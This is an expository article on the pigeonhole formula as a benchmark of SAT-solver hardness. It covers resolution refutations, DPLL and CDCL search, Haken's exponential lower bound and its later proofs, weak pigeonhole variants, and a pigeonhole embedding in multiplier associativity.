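# The pigeonhole principle as a test of SAT solvers and of low-level symbolic search

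## What is the pigeonhole formula, and how does a SAT solver attack it?

According to the pigeonhole principle, n+1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes. The proof is by counting. Each hole holds at most one pigeon, so n holes hold at most n pigeons, and at least one pigeon has no hole. The argument does not depend on which pigeon is in which hole, and it is the same for every n.

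A SAT (short for "satisfiability") solver is a program that determines whether any assignment of true or false to the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. Before a solver can work on the pigeonhole principle, someone has to rewrite it as a long list of conditions on individual pigeons and holes. The list contains no numbers to compare. The solver must show that no arrangement meets every condition, and for the most widely used type of solver, the time this takes grows exponentially with n.

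That growth contrasts with how well solvers do on many other problems. Satisfiability is the standard NP-complete problem, and most theorists expect that no algorithm solves every instance quickly. Engineers still use SAT solvers for processor verification, planning and scheduling. Buss and Nordström (2019), in *Proof Complexity and SAT Solving*, report that solvers routinely handle real-world instances with hundreds of thousands or millions of variables, but that one can construct formulas with a few hundred variables that defeat the best solvers. The pigeonhole formula for 20 holes has 420 variables. Cook and Reckhow (1979), in *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems*, introduced the formula to the study of proof length. Krajíček (2019), in *The Cook-Reckhow definition*, says it has been the prime example ever since of a formula that is hard to prove in weak systems.

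### Writing the principle as clauses

A literal is a variable or its negation, written x or ¬x. A clause joins literals with "or" (∨), so an assignment satisfies the clause if it makes at least one of its literals true. A formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) joins clauses with "and", so an assignment satisfies the formula if it satisfies every clause. A formula is satisfiable if some assignment satisfies it, and unsatisfiable otherwise. The empty clause, written ⊥, stands for contradiction because it has no literals and so can never be true.

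The pigeonhole formula PHP(n) has one variable p(i,j) for each pigeon i and each hole j, and the variable is true when pigeon i sits in hole j. That makes n(n+1) variables. The formula expresses the negation of the principle, namely that the pigeons do fit, and it needs two groups of clauses to do it. For every pigeon i there is a "some hole" clause,

p(i,1) ∨ p(i,2) ∨ … ∨ p(i,n),

which makes n+1 clauses. For every hole j and every pair of pigeons i and k there is a "not both" clause,

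¬p(i,j) ∨ ¬p(k,j).

There are n(n+1)/2 pairs of pigeons and n holes, hence n·n(n+1)/2 clauses of this kind.

With three pigeons A, B and C and two holes, write a1 for "A is in hole 1", and so on. PHP(2) then has six variables and these nine clauses:

1. a1 ∨ a2
2. b1 ∨ b2
3. c1 ∨ c2
4. ¬a1 ∨ ¬b1
5. ¬a1 ∨ ¬c1
6. ¬b1 ∨ ¬c1
7. ¬a2 ∨ ¬b2
8. ¬a2 ∨ ¬c2
9. ¬b2 ∨ ¬c2

Weber's *pigeon-2* gives the same nine clauses in the standard input format for SAT solvers, where the variables are the numbers 1 to 6 and a minus sign means negation. The condition that A and B do not share hole 1 is written "-1 -3 0", where the zero marks the end of the clause. The words "pigeon" and "hole" appear only in a comment, which the solver skips.

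For n = 10, the formula has 110 variables and 11 + 550 = 561 clauses. PHP(n) contains n(n+1)² literals, counting repetitions, which is 1,210 for ten holes. The input is therefore small, but its 110 variables have 2¹¹⁰ possible assignments, about 1.3 × 10³³.

Some versions of the formula add clauses that forbid a pigeon from occupying two holes or require every hole to contain a pigeon. PHP(n) omits these clauses and is unsatisfiable even when a pigeon is allowed to occupy several holes at once.

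### Resolution

A satisfying assignment is enough to show that a formula is satisfiable, but showing that it is unsatisfiable takes a proof. The proof system closest to SAT solvers is resolution. Its only rule derives A ∨ B from two clauses A ∨ x and B ∨ ¬x. The rule is sound because, when both clauses are true, A must be true if x is false, and B must be true if x is true. A resolution refutation of a formula is a list of clauses ending in ⊥, in which each clause either belongs to the formula or follows from two earlier clauses by the rule. Every unsatisfiable CNF formula has a resolution refutation.

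Here is a complete refutation of PHP(2). It takes up the numbering of the nine clauses above.

| Line | Derived clause | From lines | Variable removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ¬b2 ∨ c1 | 9, 3 | c2 |
| 11 | b1 ∨ c1 | 10, 2 | b2 |
| 12 | ¬a1 ∨ b1 | 11, 5 | c1 |
| 13 | ¬a1 | 12, 4 | b1 |
| 14 | ¬b1 ∨ c2 | 6, 3 | c1 |
| 15 | b2 ∨ c2 | 14, 2 | b1 |
| 16 | ¬a2 ∨ b2 | 15, 8 | c2 |
| 17 | ¬a2 | 16, 7 | b2 |
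| 18 | a1 | 17, 1 | a2 |
| 19 | ⊥ | 18, 13 | a1 |

Lines 10 and 11 show that one of B and C is in hole 1, because they cannot both be in hole 2. Lines 12 and 13 conclude that A is not in hole 1. Resolution has no rule for inferring a clause from its mirror image, so lines 14 to 17 repeat the argument with the two holes exchanged. They conclude that A is not in hole 2 either, which leaves no hole for A.

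The size of a refutation is its number of lines, which is 19 here. Its width is the number of literals in its longest clause, which is 2 here. For larger n the width is at least n, because each "some hole" clause has n literals and every refutation must use all of these clauses. Without the clause for one pigeon, the other n pigeons fit in the n holes.

### Backtracking search

A SAT solver usually searches for a satisfying assignment, and if the search fails everywhere, the failed search amounts to a refutation. The basic procedure is DPLL, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. It assigns values to variables one at a time. When all the literals in some clause are false, it goes back to the most recent choice whose other value it has not yet tried, and tries that value. If both values fail at every choice, the formula is unsatisfiable.

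Unit propagation speeds this up. When all but one of the literals in a clause are false, the last one has to be true, and the solver sets it without making a choice. In PHP(2), setting a1 to true forces b1 and c1 to be false (clauses 4 and 5), then b2 and c2 to be true (clauses 2 and 3), which makes clause 9 false. Setting a1 to false forces a2 to be true and leads to a similar collision in hole 1. The solver therefore needs only two branches to show that the formula is unsatisfiable.

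The search grows rapidly with the number of holes. Suppose the solver works pigeon by pigeon. Placing pigeon 1 in hole 1 closes that hole, which leaves PHP(n−1) for the other n pigeons and n−1 holes. When that fails, the solver moves pigeon 1 to hole 2 and must solve PHP(n−1) again, with different names for the holes. Pigeon 1 has n holes to try, so the search for PHP(n) contains n searches for PHP(n−1), and the number of dead ends is n!, which is 6 for three holes and 3,628,800 for ten. These dead ends differ only in the names of the pigeons and holes, but DPLL keeps no record of why a branch failed, so it cannot carry anything over from one branch to the next.

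Buss and Nordström explain that a DPLL search corresponds exactly to a tree-like resolution refutation, in which each derived clause serves as a premise only once. Using a clause again requires deriving it again.

### Conflict-driven clause learning

Conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL, keeps the choices and propagation of DPLL and also records new clauses learned from conflicts. *Extending CDCL to disjunctions of parity equations* (Beame and Sun, 2026) describes it as the dominant method in SAT solving today. PHP(3), with pigeons A to D and holes 1 to 3, is large enough to show how CDCL works.

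The solver begins with a decision, say a1 = true. This opens decision level 1, and the solver tags each value it assigns with the current level. Propagation then uses the "not both" clauses for hole 1 to make b1, c1 and d1 false. No other clause is down to its last literal, so the solver makes another decision, b2 = true, at level 2. Propagation now makes a2, c2 and d2 false. C and D each have only hole 3 left, so c3 and d3 both become true. That makes the clause ¬c3 ∨ ¬d3 false, which is a conflict.

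DPLL would simply try b2 = false. CDCL first works out which values caused the conflict. It starts from the false clause and goes backward through the propagated values, each time resolving the current clause with the clause that forced the value in question:

- ¬c3 ∨ ¬d3 becomes ¬c3 ∨ d1 ∨ d2, using D's "some hole" clause;
- that becomes c1 ∨ c2 ∨ d1 ∨ d2, using C's;
- two "not both" clauses for hole 2 then replace d2 and c2 by ¬b2, which leaves ¬b2 ∨ c1 ∨ d1.

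The analysis stops here because only one literal in the clause, ¬b2, concerns a value from the current level. Researchers call such a clause asserting, and call the rule of stopping at the first one 1UIP, for "first unique implication point". The solver adds the clause to the formula. The clause means that if pigeon B is in hole 2, then C or D is in hole 1.

The solver then jumps back to the highest level among the learned clause's other literals, which is level 1, and discards every assignment it made after that level. In a large formula, this jump can skip many levels whose decisions had no part in the conflict. At level 1, c1 and d1 are false, so the new clause forces b2 to be false. B must then take hole 3, which leaves only hole 2 for both C and D, and a second conflict arises without any new decision. The solver learns the one-literal clause ¬a1 from this conflict and returns to level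 0, where no decisions are in force. This permanently rules out placing A in hole 1, but the solver must still do the same kind of search for A in hole 2.

From time to time the solver also restarts, dropping all its decisions but keeping the learned clauses. It can then choose different variables to decide on. A common rule for choosing them, VSIDS, gives each variable a score that rises when the variable takes part in a conflict and decays afterward. The solver picks the variable with the highest score. Practical solvers also delete many learned clauses to save memory and keep propagation fast. The solver stops when it finds a satisfying assignment or reaches a conflict at level 0. A conflict at level 0 doesn't depend on any decision, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable".

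### From a solver's run to a proof

To prove that some formula is slow for every version of this procedure, we need a definition of "proof" that covers the record of a run. Cook and Reckhow gave a very general one. Let L be a set of strings, such as all tautologies (formulas that are true under every assignment) or all unsatisfiable CNF formulas. A proof system for L is a function f that maps strings onto L and can be computed in polynomial time. If f(x) = y, then x is a proof of y. Because f maps onto L, every member of L has a proof and nothing else does. Because f runs in polynomial time, checking a proof is quick relative to the proof's length, although finding one may not be.

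Resolution fits this definition. The function f checks whether a string is a correct resolution refutation of some formula F. If so, it outputs F; otherwise, it outputs a fixed unsatisfiable formula. Cook and Reckhow called a system polynomially bounded if every member y of L has a proof no longer than some fixed polynomial in the length of y. They showed that a polynomially bounded system for the tautologies exists only if the class NP is closed under complement, which would mean, roughly, that short certificates exist for "no" answers wherever they exist for "yes" answers. They conjectured that no conventional system is polynomially bounded. They compared systems by simulation. One system p-simulates another if a polynomial-time procedure translates every proof in the second into a proof of the same statement in the first.

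A CDCL run that ends in "unsatisfiable" contains a resolution refutation, and PHP(2) shows how to read it off. The solver decides a1 = true and reaches a conflict at clause 9. Its conflict analysis goes backward through c2, b2, c1 and b1, deriving exactly lines 10 to 13 of the table, and the solver learns ¬a1. Back at level 0, propagation makes a2 true, b2 and c2 false, and b1 and c1 true, which violates clause 6. The same backward analysis from clause 6 gives lines 14 to 19, completing the refutation after one decision and two conflicts.

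This works for every run, regardless of how the solver picks its decisions, which clause it learns from a conflict, or when it restarts. Beame, Kautz and Sabharwal (2011), in *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Potential of Clause Learning*, proved that each learned clause follows from the clauses already present by a chain of resolution steps that removes no variable twice, so on a formula with v variables the chain has at most v steps. Joining the chains in order gives a refutation of the original formula that is at most v times as long as the sequence of branching choices in the run.

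So a lower bound on proof size also gives a lower bound on running time. If the shortest resolution refutation of PHP(n) has S lines, then every CDCL run on it makes at least S/(n(n+1)) branching choices. Since S grows exponentially in n, this number does too. No heuristic can avoid this bound, because it holds even for a solver that makes the best possible choice at every point.

The argument applies only to unsatisfiable formulas and to reasoning that resolution can express. With n pigeons and n holes, the formula is satisfiable, and a solver might find a correct placement on its first attempt. Modern solvers also simplify formulas before and during the search, sometimes by methods outside resolution, and record their work in proof formats richer than resolution. Buss and Nordström add that resolution lower bounds still often accompany hardness in practice.

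### How much of resolution can a solver reach?

In principle, CDCL can match any resolution proof. If it could find only a weak subset of them, we would learn little about resolution from its failure on a formula. Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche (2009), in *On the Power of Clause-Learning SAT Solvers with Restarts*, proved that solvers which learn asserting clauses p-simulate general resolution. Earlier versions of the result needed a modified solver or a specially prepared input.

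The proof relies on a property that Atserias, Fichte and Thurley (2014) call absorption in *Clause-Learning Algorithms with Many Restarts and Bounded-Width Resolution*. A set of clauses absorbs a clause C if, whenever all literals of C but one are false, unit propagation either makes the last one true or reaches a conflict. The solver then behaves as though it had learned C, even if C is not stored. In PHP(2), for example, the nine original clauses absorb b1 ∨ c1, line 11 of the refutation. If b1 is false, propagation puts B in hole 2 and C in hole 1. The original clauses do not absorb ¬a1, since nothing propagates before the first decision. The solver therefore had to learn line 13 but did not need to store lines 10 to 12.

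To imitate a given refutation, the solver takes its clauses in order and decides the literals of each clause false. The clause's two premises are already absorbed, so propagation leads to a conflict, and the solver learns a new clause and restarts. After a polynomial number of these rounds, the target clause is absorbed too, and the solver moves to the next. According to *Limits of CDCL Learning via Merge Resolution* (Vinyals, Li and colleagues, 2023), the original analysis gives a run of order v⁴·L steps for a formula with v variables and a refutation of length L. Later work reduced the factor to v³. Vinyals and colleagues showed that some loss is unavoidable, because some formulas have resolution refutations of linear length but require quadratic length in CDCL with the standard kinds of clause learning.

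This result rests on strong assumptions. The solver restarts often and never deletes a learned clause, whereas real solvers delete most of them. The strongest assumption is that its decisions follow a short refutation that someone must already know. Atserias and colleagues proved a weaker result without that last assumption. In their model, the solver decides at random, restarts after every conflict, and never deletes a learned clause. If a formula has a refutation of width k, this solver detects unsatisfiability with high probability after at most on the order of v²ᵏ⁺² conflicts, which is polynomial in v for fixed k. This bound doesn't help with the pigeonhole formula, because k is at least n and the exponent therefore grows with the number of holes.

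*Towards a Complexity-theoretic Understanding of Restarts in SAT solvers* (2020) explains that it is an open question whether the restarts are necessary. CDCL without restarts, given ideal decisions, is known to be strictly stronger than regular resolution, the restricted form of resolution in which no variable is removed twice along any path of the proof.

A solver cannot be expected to always make ideal decisions, however. Samar, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026), in *An Exponential Separation between Deterministic CDCL and DPLL Solvers*, cite a theorem that no deterministic algorithm can always find short resolution proofs unless P = NP, and results that CDCL with VSIDS-like decisions misses some of them whether or not P = NP. They study a formula which denies that every finite ordered set has a smallest element. It has short resolution refutations but no short tree-like ones. They prove that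 CDCL solves it in polynomial time with a version of VSIDS that at least halves old scores after each conflict. In experiments they cite, the solver Glucose also took polynomial time on the formula when scores kept 60 percent of their value, but not when they kept 95 percent.

That formula has a short refutation, so the outcome depends on whether the heuristic leads the solver to it. No heuristic can find a short resolution refutation of the pigeonhole formula, because Armin Haken proved in 1985 that every resolution refutation of it is exponentially long.

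## Why must every resolution proof be exponentially long?

Haken (1985) proved in *The intractability of resolution* that, for some constant c greater than 1, every resolution refutation of PHP(n) has at least cⁿ lines once n is large enough. He concluded that no polynomial in the length of a formula bounds the length of its shortest resolution proof. G. S. Tseitin had proved an exponential bound in 1970, but only for regular resolution. Until Haken's paper, nobody knew whether general resolution also required exponentially long proofs.

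PHP(n) has infinitely many refutations, so a proof of the theorem must find a property they all share rather than inspect each one. Haken showed that every refutation must contain exponentially many clauses with a very large number of literals. *Simplified and improved resolution lower bounds* (Beame and Pitassi, 1996) made the argument much shorter, and *Lower Bounds for Resolution* (Worrell, 2024) gives a two-page version with an explicit constant. The proof below follows Worrell and writes N = n+1 for the number of pigeons.

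### Critical assignments

The proof uses only the assignments that come closest to satisfying PHP(n). Most assignments are much further from describing a placement of pigeons, for example because they put one pigeon in four holes or leave half the holes empty. An assignment is critical if it puts n of the n+1 pigeons into the n holes, one in each, and leaves the remaining pigeon without a hole. Each critical assignment makes exactly one clause of PHP(n) false, the "some hole" clause of the pigeon left out. In PHP(2), for example, the critical assignment that puts A in hole 1 and C in hole 2 leaves out B, so it makes only clause 2, b1 ∨ b2, false.

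Under a critical assignment, every hole contains exactly one pigeon, so pigeon i is not in hole j exactly when some other pigeon is. A negative literal ¬p(i,j) can therefore be replaced by the disjunction of the positive literals p(k,j) for all other pigeons k. In PHP(2), ¬a1 becomes b1 ∨ c1. Replacing every negative literal in a clause this way gives its positive form, which is true under exactly the same critical assignments as the original clause.

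Replacing each line of any refutation of PHP(n) by its positive form leaves the number of lines unchanged. A critical assignment that makes both premises of a step true still makes the conclusion true. The lower-bound proof needs only this property, so it works even though the new list is no longer a resolution refutation.

### Every refutation has a clause with a very long positive form

The weight of a clause C is the size of the smallest set of pigeons such that every critical assignment that houses all of them makes C true. A "some hole" clause has weight 1, because it is true whenever its pigeon has a hole. A "not both" clause has weight 0, because every critical assignment satisfies it. The empty clause has weight N, because for any smaller set, some critical assignment houses the whole set and leaves out a pigeon outside it, and no assignment can make the empty clause true.

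When a resolution step derives C from D and E, the weight of C is at most the sum of the weights of D and E, because housing both the pigeons that guarantee D and those that guarantee E also guarantees C. The weights start at 0 or 1 and end at N, so some clause in the list is the first to weigh at least N/3. Both its premises weigh less than N/3, so every refutation contains a clause whose weight is at least N/3 but less than 2N/3.

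Let C be such a clause in positive form, and let W be a smallest set of pigeons that guarantees C, with size w. Pick a pigeon i in W. Since the rest of W does not guarantee C, some critical assignment places all those pigeons but makes C false. That assignment must leave out i. Now pick a pigeon k outside W, and let j be its hole. Removing k and moving i into hole j gives another critical assignment, which places all of W and therefore makes C true. Only p(i,j) has changed from false to true, and C has no negative literals, so p(i,j) must be one of its literals.

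There are w possible choices of i, and each gives N−w different literals, one for each choice of k, because the pigeons k are all in different holes. Hence C has at least w(N−w) literals, which is at least 2N²/9 with w between N/3 and 2N/3. For 30 pigeons and 29 holes, this is at least 200 of the 870 variables.

Line 11 of the refutation of PHP(2), b1 ∨ c1, is a small example. Its smallest guaranteeing set is {B, C}, so w = 2 and N−w = 1. The clause is false under the critical assignment that leaves out B and puts A in hole 1. Replacing A with B in hole 1 makes the clause true, so the clause must contain b1. The same exchange with C left out instead of B shows that it must also contain c1.

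The bound applies to positive forms, which can be much longer than the original clauses because each negative literal becomes n positive ones. PHP(n) has refutations of width only n. *On Resolution Complexity of Matching Principles* (Dantchev, 2002) gives one whose main clauses consist of negative literals, and each of these clauses rules out one placement of the first k pigeons. There are so many placements that the refutation has n! lines, up to a polynomial factor.

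### A short refutation would lose all its long clauses

A refutation with only one long clause could still be short, so the rest of the proof shows that there must be many. If there were only a few, placing some of the pigeons in advance could eliminate them all, which would contradict the previous argument that every refutation has at least one.

A positive form is wide if it has at least N²/8 literals. Suppose the list contains ℓ wide forms. The formula has fewer than N² variables, so each wide form contains more than an eighth of them. By averaging, some variable p(i,j) occurs in at least ℓ/8 of the wide forms. Beyersdorff points out at a similar step in *Introduction to Proof Complexity* (2026) that this kind of averaging itself uses the pigeonhole principle.

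Now we fix pigeon i in hole j. This makes every clause containing p(i,j) true, so we remove those clauses, which include at least an eighth of the wide ones. In the remaining clauses, all literals about pigeon i or hole j are now false, so we delete them. This leaves a list of the same kind for one fewer pigeon and one fewer hole, with at most 7ℓ/8 wide clauses.

After N/4 rounds, at most (7/8)^(N/4) · ℓ wide clauses remain. The list now covers 3N/4 pigeons, so by the previous argument it must still contain a clause with at least 2/9 · (3N/4)² = N²/8 literals. That clause is wide, so (7/8)^(N/4) · ℓ is at least 1. Therefore ℓ is at least (8/7)^(N/4), which is more than 2^(N/21). Since N = n+1, every resolution refutation of PHP(n) has at least 2^((n+1)/21) lines.

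Worrell's formula also contains the optional clauses that PHP(n) omits, which require that no pigeon is in two holes and no hole is empty. All critical assignments satisfy these clauses, so the lower bound still holds when a refutation uses them. In *Proof Complexity Notes*, Beame sets the threshold for a wide clause at a tenth of the variables instead of an eighth and obtains a lower bound of 2^(N/20).

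### How large is the bound, and how tight?

The proved bound, 2^((n+1)/21), is tiny for small n. Any refutation must include every clause of PHP(n), because removing any one makes the formula satisfiable, so the number of clauses is already a lower bound on its length. The proved bound exceeds that number only from n = 552 on, and Beame's slightly better constant lowers this threshold by only about thirty holes.

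Dantchev describes a refutation in n stages that also gives an upper bound. The clauses at stage k express that the first k+1 pigeons do not fit into k holes. Resolution cannot state this once for all choices of k holes, so the refutation has a separate clause for each choice. The clause for a set T of k holes contains all the variables that put one of the first k+1 pigeons in a hole outside T. At stage 0 the clause is the "some hole" clause of pigeon 1. At stage n no hole lies outside T, so the clause is empty.

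Deriving each clause of stage k from the previous stage takes k² + k resolution steps. For each hole j in T, the refutation takes the previous stage's clause for T without j and uses k "not both" clauses to replace each mention of hole j with ¬p(k+1,j). It then resolves the k resulting clauses, one after another, with the "some hole" clause of pigeon k+1. Stage k has one clause for each k-element set of holes, so the stages take n(n+3)·2^(n−2) steps in total. For n = 2 that is 10, the number of derived lines in the refutation of PHP(2) given earlier.

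| Holes n | Clauses in PHP(n) | Proved minimum number of lines | Steps in Dantchev's refutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 561 | 1.4 | 33,280 |
| 20 | 4,221 | 2 | 1.2 × 10⁸ |
| 100 | 505,101 | 28 | 3.3 × 10³³ |
| 500 | 62,625,501 | 1.5 × 10⁷ | 2.1 × 10¹⁵⁵ |
| 1,000 | 500,501,001 | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ | 2.7 × 10³⁰⁶ |

Together, the two bounds show that the logarithm of the shortest refutation's size grows in proportion to n, with a factor somewhere between 1/21 and 1. The 1/21 comes from a proof designed to be simple, and there is no reason to think that refutations anywhere near that short exist.

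*Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (Liew, 2026) cites Haken's bound as the reason state-of-the-art solvers fail on the pigeonhole formula for modest values of n. This is right about the growth, but the proved bound does not rule out a short refutation for 20 holes, and even for 1,000 holes it guarantees only about 220 million branching choices in a CDCL run. The upper bound gives a better sense of the scale. A program that followed Dantchev's refutation exactly, at a million resolution steps a second, would need two minutes for 20 holes, three days for 30, and more than 23,000 years for 50. A real solver also has to find a refutation, and nothing guides it toward Dantchev's.

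Clause learning does help on the pigeonhole formula. Dantchev proved that every tree-like refutation, the kind that a DPLL search produces, has size at least 2 to a power of order n log n. This is also how n! grows, so the n! dead ends of the pigeon-by-pigeon search are close to unavoidable for DPLL. Reusing derived clauses reduces the refutation size from roughly n! to roughly 2ⁿ.

### What it means that resolution cannot count

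Nordström and de Rezende (2023) put Haken's result informally by saying that resolution "has no clue how to count". Counting requires only the number of full holes, but Dantchev's refutation has to record which holes are full. With 20 holes, the fact that 11 pigeons do not fit into 10 holes becomes 184,756 clauses, one for each set of 10 holes. *Resolution Lower Bounds Via The Pigeonhole Principle* (Pitassi and Orshansky, 2025) gives the same reason to expect the theorem. A refutation has to remove the holes from its clauses one at a time, and each layer needs about as many clauses as there are sets of holes of the relevant size.

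A second proof of the theorem, by Pavel Pudlák, shows why even a cleverer refutation can't avoid the list of sets. It turns a refutation into a game. In Nordström and de Rezende's version, a Defendant claims to have housed all n+1 pigeons, and a Prosecutor asks questions such as "is pigeon 3 in hole 5?". The Prosecutor writes the answers in a record and may erase some of them later. The Prosecutor wins once the record shows a contradiction, either two pigeons in one hole or a pigeon that is in none of the n holes.

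The Prosecutor remembers only the answers on record and follows an instruction book. The book has one page for each record that can come up, giving the next question to ask or the notes to erase. A refutation with L lines yields a book with at most about 2L pages. The Prosecutor starts at the empty clause and walks backward through the refutation, asking at each step about the variable that the resolution step removed and moving to the premise that the answer makes false. The record contains just the values that make the current clause false. A refutation must therefore be long if every winning book has many pages.

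The Defendant secretly places n/4 randomly chosen pigeons in n/4 random holes and answers all questions about them accordingly. The Defendant answers "no" to questions about any other pigeon until the record excludes n/2 holes for it. The Defendant then picks a free hole for that pigeon and answers accordingly as long as the record still contains that much information about it. The Defendant runs out of free holes only after the Prosecutor has a record that contains, for each of at least n/4 pigeons at once, either its hole or n/2 holes where it is not.

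For any one record of this kind, on average about n/16 of its well-examined pigeons are among those the Defendant placed in secret, and each of these agrees with the record with probability at most 2/3. The probability that the whole record fits the secret placement is therefore exponentially small. Yet some such record must come up in every game, whatever the placement, so the book needs exponentially many of them. The notes can only be about individual pigeons and holes, not totals such as the number of pigeons in the first ten holes.

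### The relation between size and width

The proof above goes from long clauses to long refutations, and Eli Ben-Sasson and Avi Wigderson turned this step into a general theorem in 2001. Take an unsatisfiable formula with v variables whose longest clause has w₀ literals, and suppose every refutation of it has width at least w. Then every refutation has size at least

exp(c · (w − w₀)² / v)

for some fixed constant c > 0. For tree-like refutations the bound is 2^(w−w₀).

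Beyersdorff proves the theorem by showing how to turn a short refutation into a narrow one. Let S be the size of the refutation, and call a clause fat if it has more than d = √(2v ln S) literals. The v variables give only 2v literals, so one of them occurs in at least a fraction d/2v of the fat clauses. Making that literal true removes all those clauses. Making it false leaves a formula with one fewer variable. By induction, both simplified formulas have narrow refutations, and combining them adds at most one literal to the width. After about d rounds no fat clauses are left, so the original formula has a refutation of width at most w₀ + 2d. So if every refutation is wide, S must be large.

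The theorem gives no useful lower bound when applied directly to PHP(n). The "some hole" clauses already have n literals, and Dantchev's narrow refutation has width n, so w − w₀ is zero. Breaking up the long clauses with auxiliary variables would not help, because the theorem divides the square of the width by the number of variables, and both are of order n².

Making the formula sparser avoids this problem. Suppose each pigeon may use only five particular holes. Setting all the other variables to false turns any refutation of PHP(n) into a refutation of the sparse formula with no more lines, so a lower bound on refutation size for the sparse formula also holds for PHP(n). The sparse formula has at most 5(n+1) variables and no clause with more than five literals. If its refutations need width proportional to n, then by the theorem they also need size exponential in n.

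To force wide clauses, the five holes for each pigeon must be chosen so that the lists form an expander graph. Here this means that for any set of at most n/d₀ pigeons, where d₀ is a constant, the number of holes available to exactly one pigeon in the set is at least the size of the set. Such graphs exist, and the argument about weights then carries over. Some clause in the refutation depends on a medium-sized set of pigeons, and it has to mention every hole that only one pigeon in that set can use. Otherwise, that pigeon could be moved into the hole without affecting the clause. The width is therefore at least n/(2d₀), which again implies Haken's theorem.

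This second argument shows that five choices of hole per pigeon are enough to make the problem hard, so the hardness of PHP(n) does not come from its long clauses or from letting every pigeon use any hole.

### Many more pigeons than holes

Refuting the formula for n+1 pigeons requires an exact count, since n pigeons would fit, but a rough estimate would do for 2n or n² pigeons. Researchers call these versions with many more pigeons the weak pigeonhole principle. *Exponential Resolution Lower Bounds for Weak Pigeonhole Principle and Perfect Matching Formulas* (de Rezende, Nordström and colleagues, 2025) describes them as a way to measure how well a proof system can count approximately. Extra pigeons never make refutation harder, because the formula for m pigeons contains PHP(n), so one can refute it using only n+1 of the pigeons.

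The principle becomes easier to refute when the number of pigeons, m, is very large. In *Resolution and the Weak Pigeonhole Principle*, Buss and Pitassi gave refutations of size exponential only in √(n log n) when m is roughly that large too. For the range between the two cases, Dantchev gave refutations of size 2 to a power of order (n log n)/log m + log m. The construction splits the holes into two groups and the pigeons into blocks, with more pigeons in each block than holes in the first group. At least one pigeon from each block must then go to the second group, so each block can act as a single pigeon in a smaller problem of the same kind. Extra pigeons don't shorten tree-like refutations, whose size stays at 2 to a power of order n log n for every m.

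Lower bounds were much harder to get. Refinements of Haken's method give a bound of exp(n²/m), which is trivial once m reaches n². Ran Raz proved that resolution needs size exp(n^ε), for some fixed ε > 0, however many pigeons there are. Alexander Razborov improved this to exp(Ω(n/log² m)), where Ω hides a constant factor, and extended it to the versions of the formula with extra clauses. This implies a bound of exp(Ω(n^(1/3))) for every m. Razborov's bound gives this directly when log m is at most about n^(1/3). A refutation that uses more pigeons than that needs exponentially many lines just to include their clauses.

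The exponent in Razborov's lower bound is smaller than the one in Dantchev's upper bound, and Dantchev conjectured that his upper bound is the true value. Either way, resolution proofs must be long even when a rough estimate, rather than an exact count, would show that the pigeons don't fit. A person can refute the claim that a million pigeons fit into a thousand holes by comparing the two numbers. Resolution has no comparably short refutation, although the bound's hidden constant prevents us from calculating a minimum length for this case.

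De Rezende and colleagues combined both kinds of restriction by taking many pigeons and opening only a few holes to each. They proved that for every k and every small ε > 0, if each of nᵏ pigeons gets a constant number of randomly chosen holes, with the constant depending on k and ε, then resolution refutations still require size exp(Ω(n^(1−ε))) with high probability. The result holds even when the formula forbids a pigeon from taking two holes. The proof calls a pigeon "heavy" in a clause if almost any hole it could take would make the clause true. It shows that a short refutation could be rewritten so that each clause has few heavy pigeons, and that no such refutation exists. In the full formula, all pigeons are interchangeable and so are all holes, and many earlier proofs relied on that symmetry. The formula remains hard even when a random choice of holes destroys it.

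### Hardness outside the pigeonhole formula

Exponential lower bounds for resolution are not rare, which partly answers the objection that one contrived family of formulas says little about the problems solvers are for. Beame's notes prove such a bound for random formulas. If a formula has randomly chosen clauses of three literals, and six times as many clauses as variables, then with probability approaching 1 it is unsatisfiable and every resolution refutation of it is exponentially long in the number of variables. Dantchev proved a bound for the mutilated chessboard, a board with two opposite corners removed, which dominoes cannot cover because it has 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other. That puzzle had been a challenge to automated theorem provers since 1964.

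Unlike random formulas and puzzles, multiplication arises in practical engineering. To check a hardware multiplier or cryptographic code, a verification tool typically turns each bit of a number into a variable and each operation into a circuit encoded as clauses, a translation known as bit-blasting. SAT solvers handle the resulting formulas well when the code contains additions and comparisons, but badly when it contains multiplications. Liew cites an evaluation on multiplier benchmarks from the 2025 SAT Competition in which the modern solver Kissat did no better than the twenty-year-old MiniSat.

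For a long time nobody knew whether solvers struggled with multiplier circuits because short resolution proofs did not exist or because the solvers could not find them. In 2016 Armin Biere conjectured that even the commutative law, xy = yx, has only exponentially long resolution refutations when stated for multiplier circuits. Beame and Liew disproved this in 2019 by constructing refutations of polynomial size, though the bound on their size grows as n⁶ log n for n-bit numbers. In later experiments, CDCL solvers did not find such refutations even with substantial guidance.

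For associativity, by contrast, Liew proved in October 2026 that every resolution refutation of the claim that (xy)z and x(yz) can differ, where x, y and z are n-bit numbers, has size at least 2^(Ω((n/log n)^(1/4))). The bound covers the standard circuit designs that tools use for bit-blasting. Liew proved it by finding a pigeonhole problem inside the multiplication.

In long multiplication, bit i of x times bit j of y goes into column i+j, and the product is the sum of the columns. Suppose there are m+1 pigeons and m holes, and each pigeon may use only a few holes. Each pigeon u gets a position i(u) in the number x, and each hole v gets a position k(v) in the number z. The bits at these positions are 1, and all other bits of x and z are 0. For each hole v that pigeon u may use, the bit of y at position K − i(u) − k(v) is free, where K is a fixed number. This bit is 1 if u sits in v. All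 other bits of y are 0.

In the product xy, the free bits for hole v all fall into column K − k(v), so the digits there give the number of pigeons in v. Liew fixes those digits to represent 1. In yz, the free bits for pigeon u all fall into column K − i(u), and Liew fixes the digits there to represent 1 as well, so that each pigeon has exactly one hole. Multiplying xy by z then moves one 1 for each hole into column K, for a total of m. Multiplying x by yz moves one 1 for each pigeon into the same column, for a total of m+1. The two products therefore differ, as the formula requires, if m+1 pigeons can be matched with m holes. A refutation of the associativity formula thus contains a refutation of that matching, and their sizes differ by at most a constant factor.

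The positions must be far enough apart that carries from one don't reach the next, and unrelated pairs must not land in the same column. This takes numbers with about m⁴ log m bits, which gives the fourth root in the bound. Liew used a sparse expander version of the pigeonhole formula, for which Itsykson, Slabodkin and Sokolov had already proved a lower bound. The full formula would not have worked, because the translation needs a new variable for every Boolean function of the variables at a pigeon or hole. Each hole has a variable for each of the n+1 pigeons, so the number of such functions is doubly exponential.

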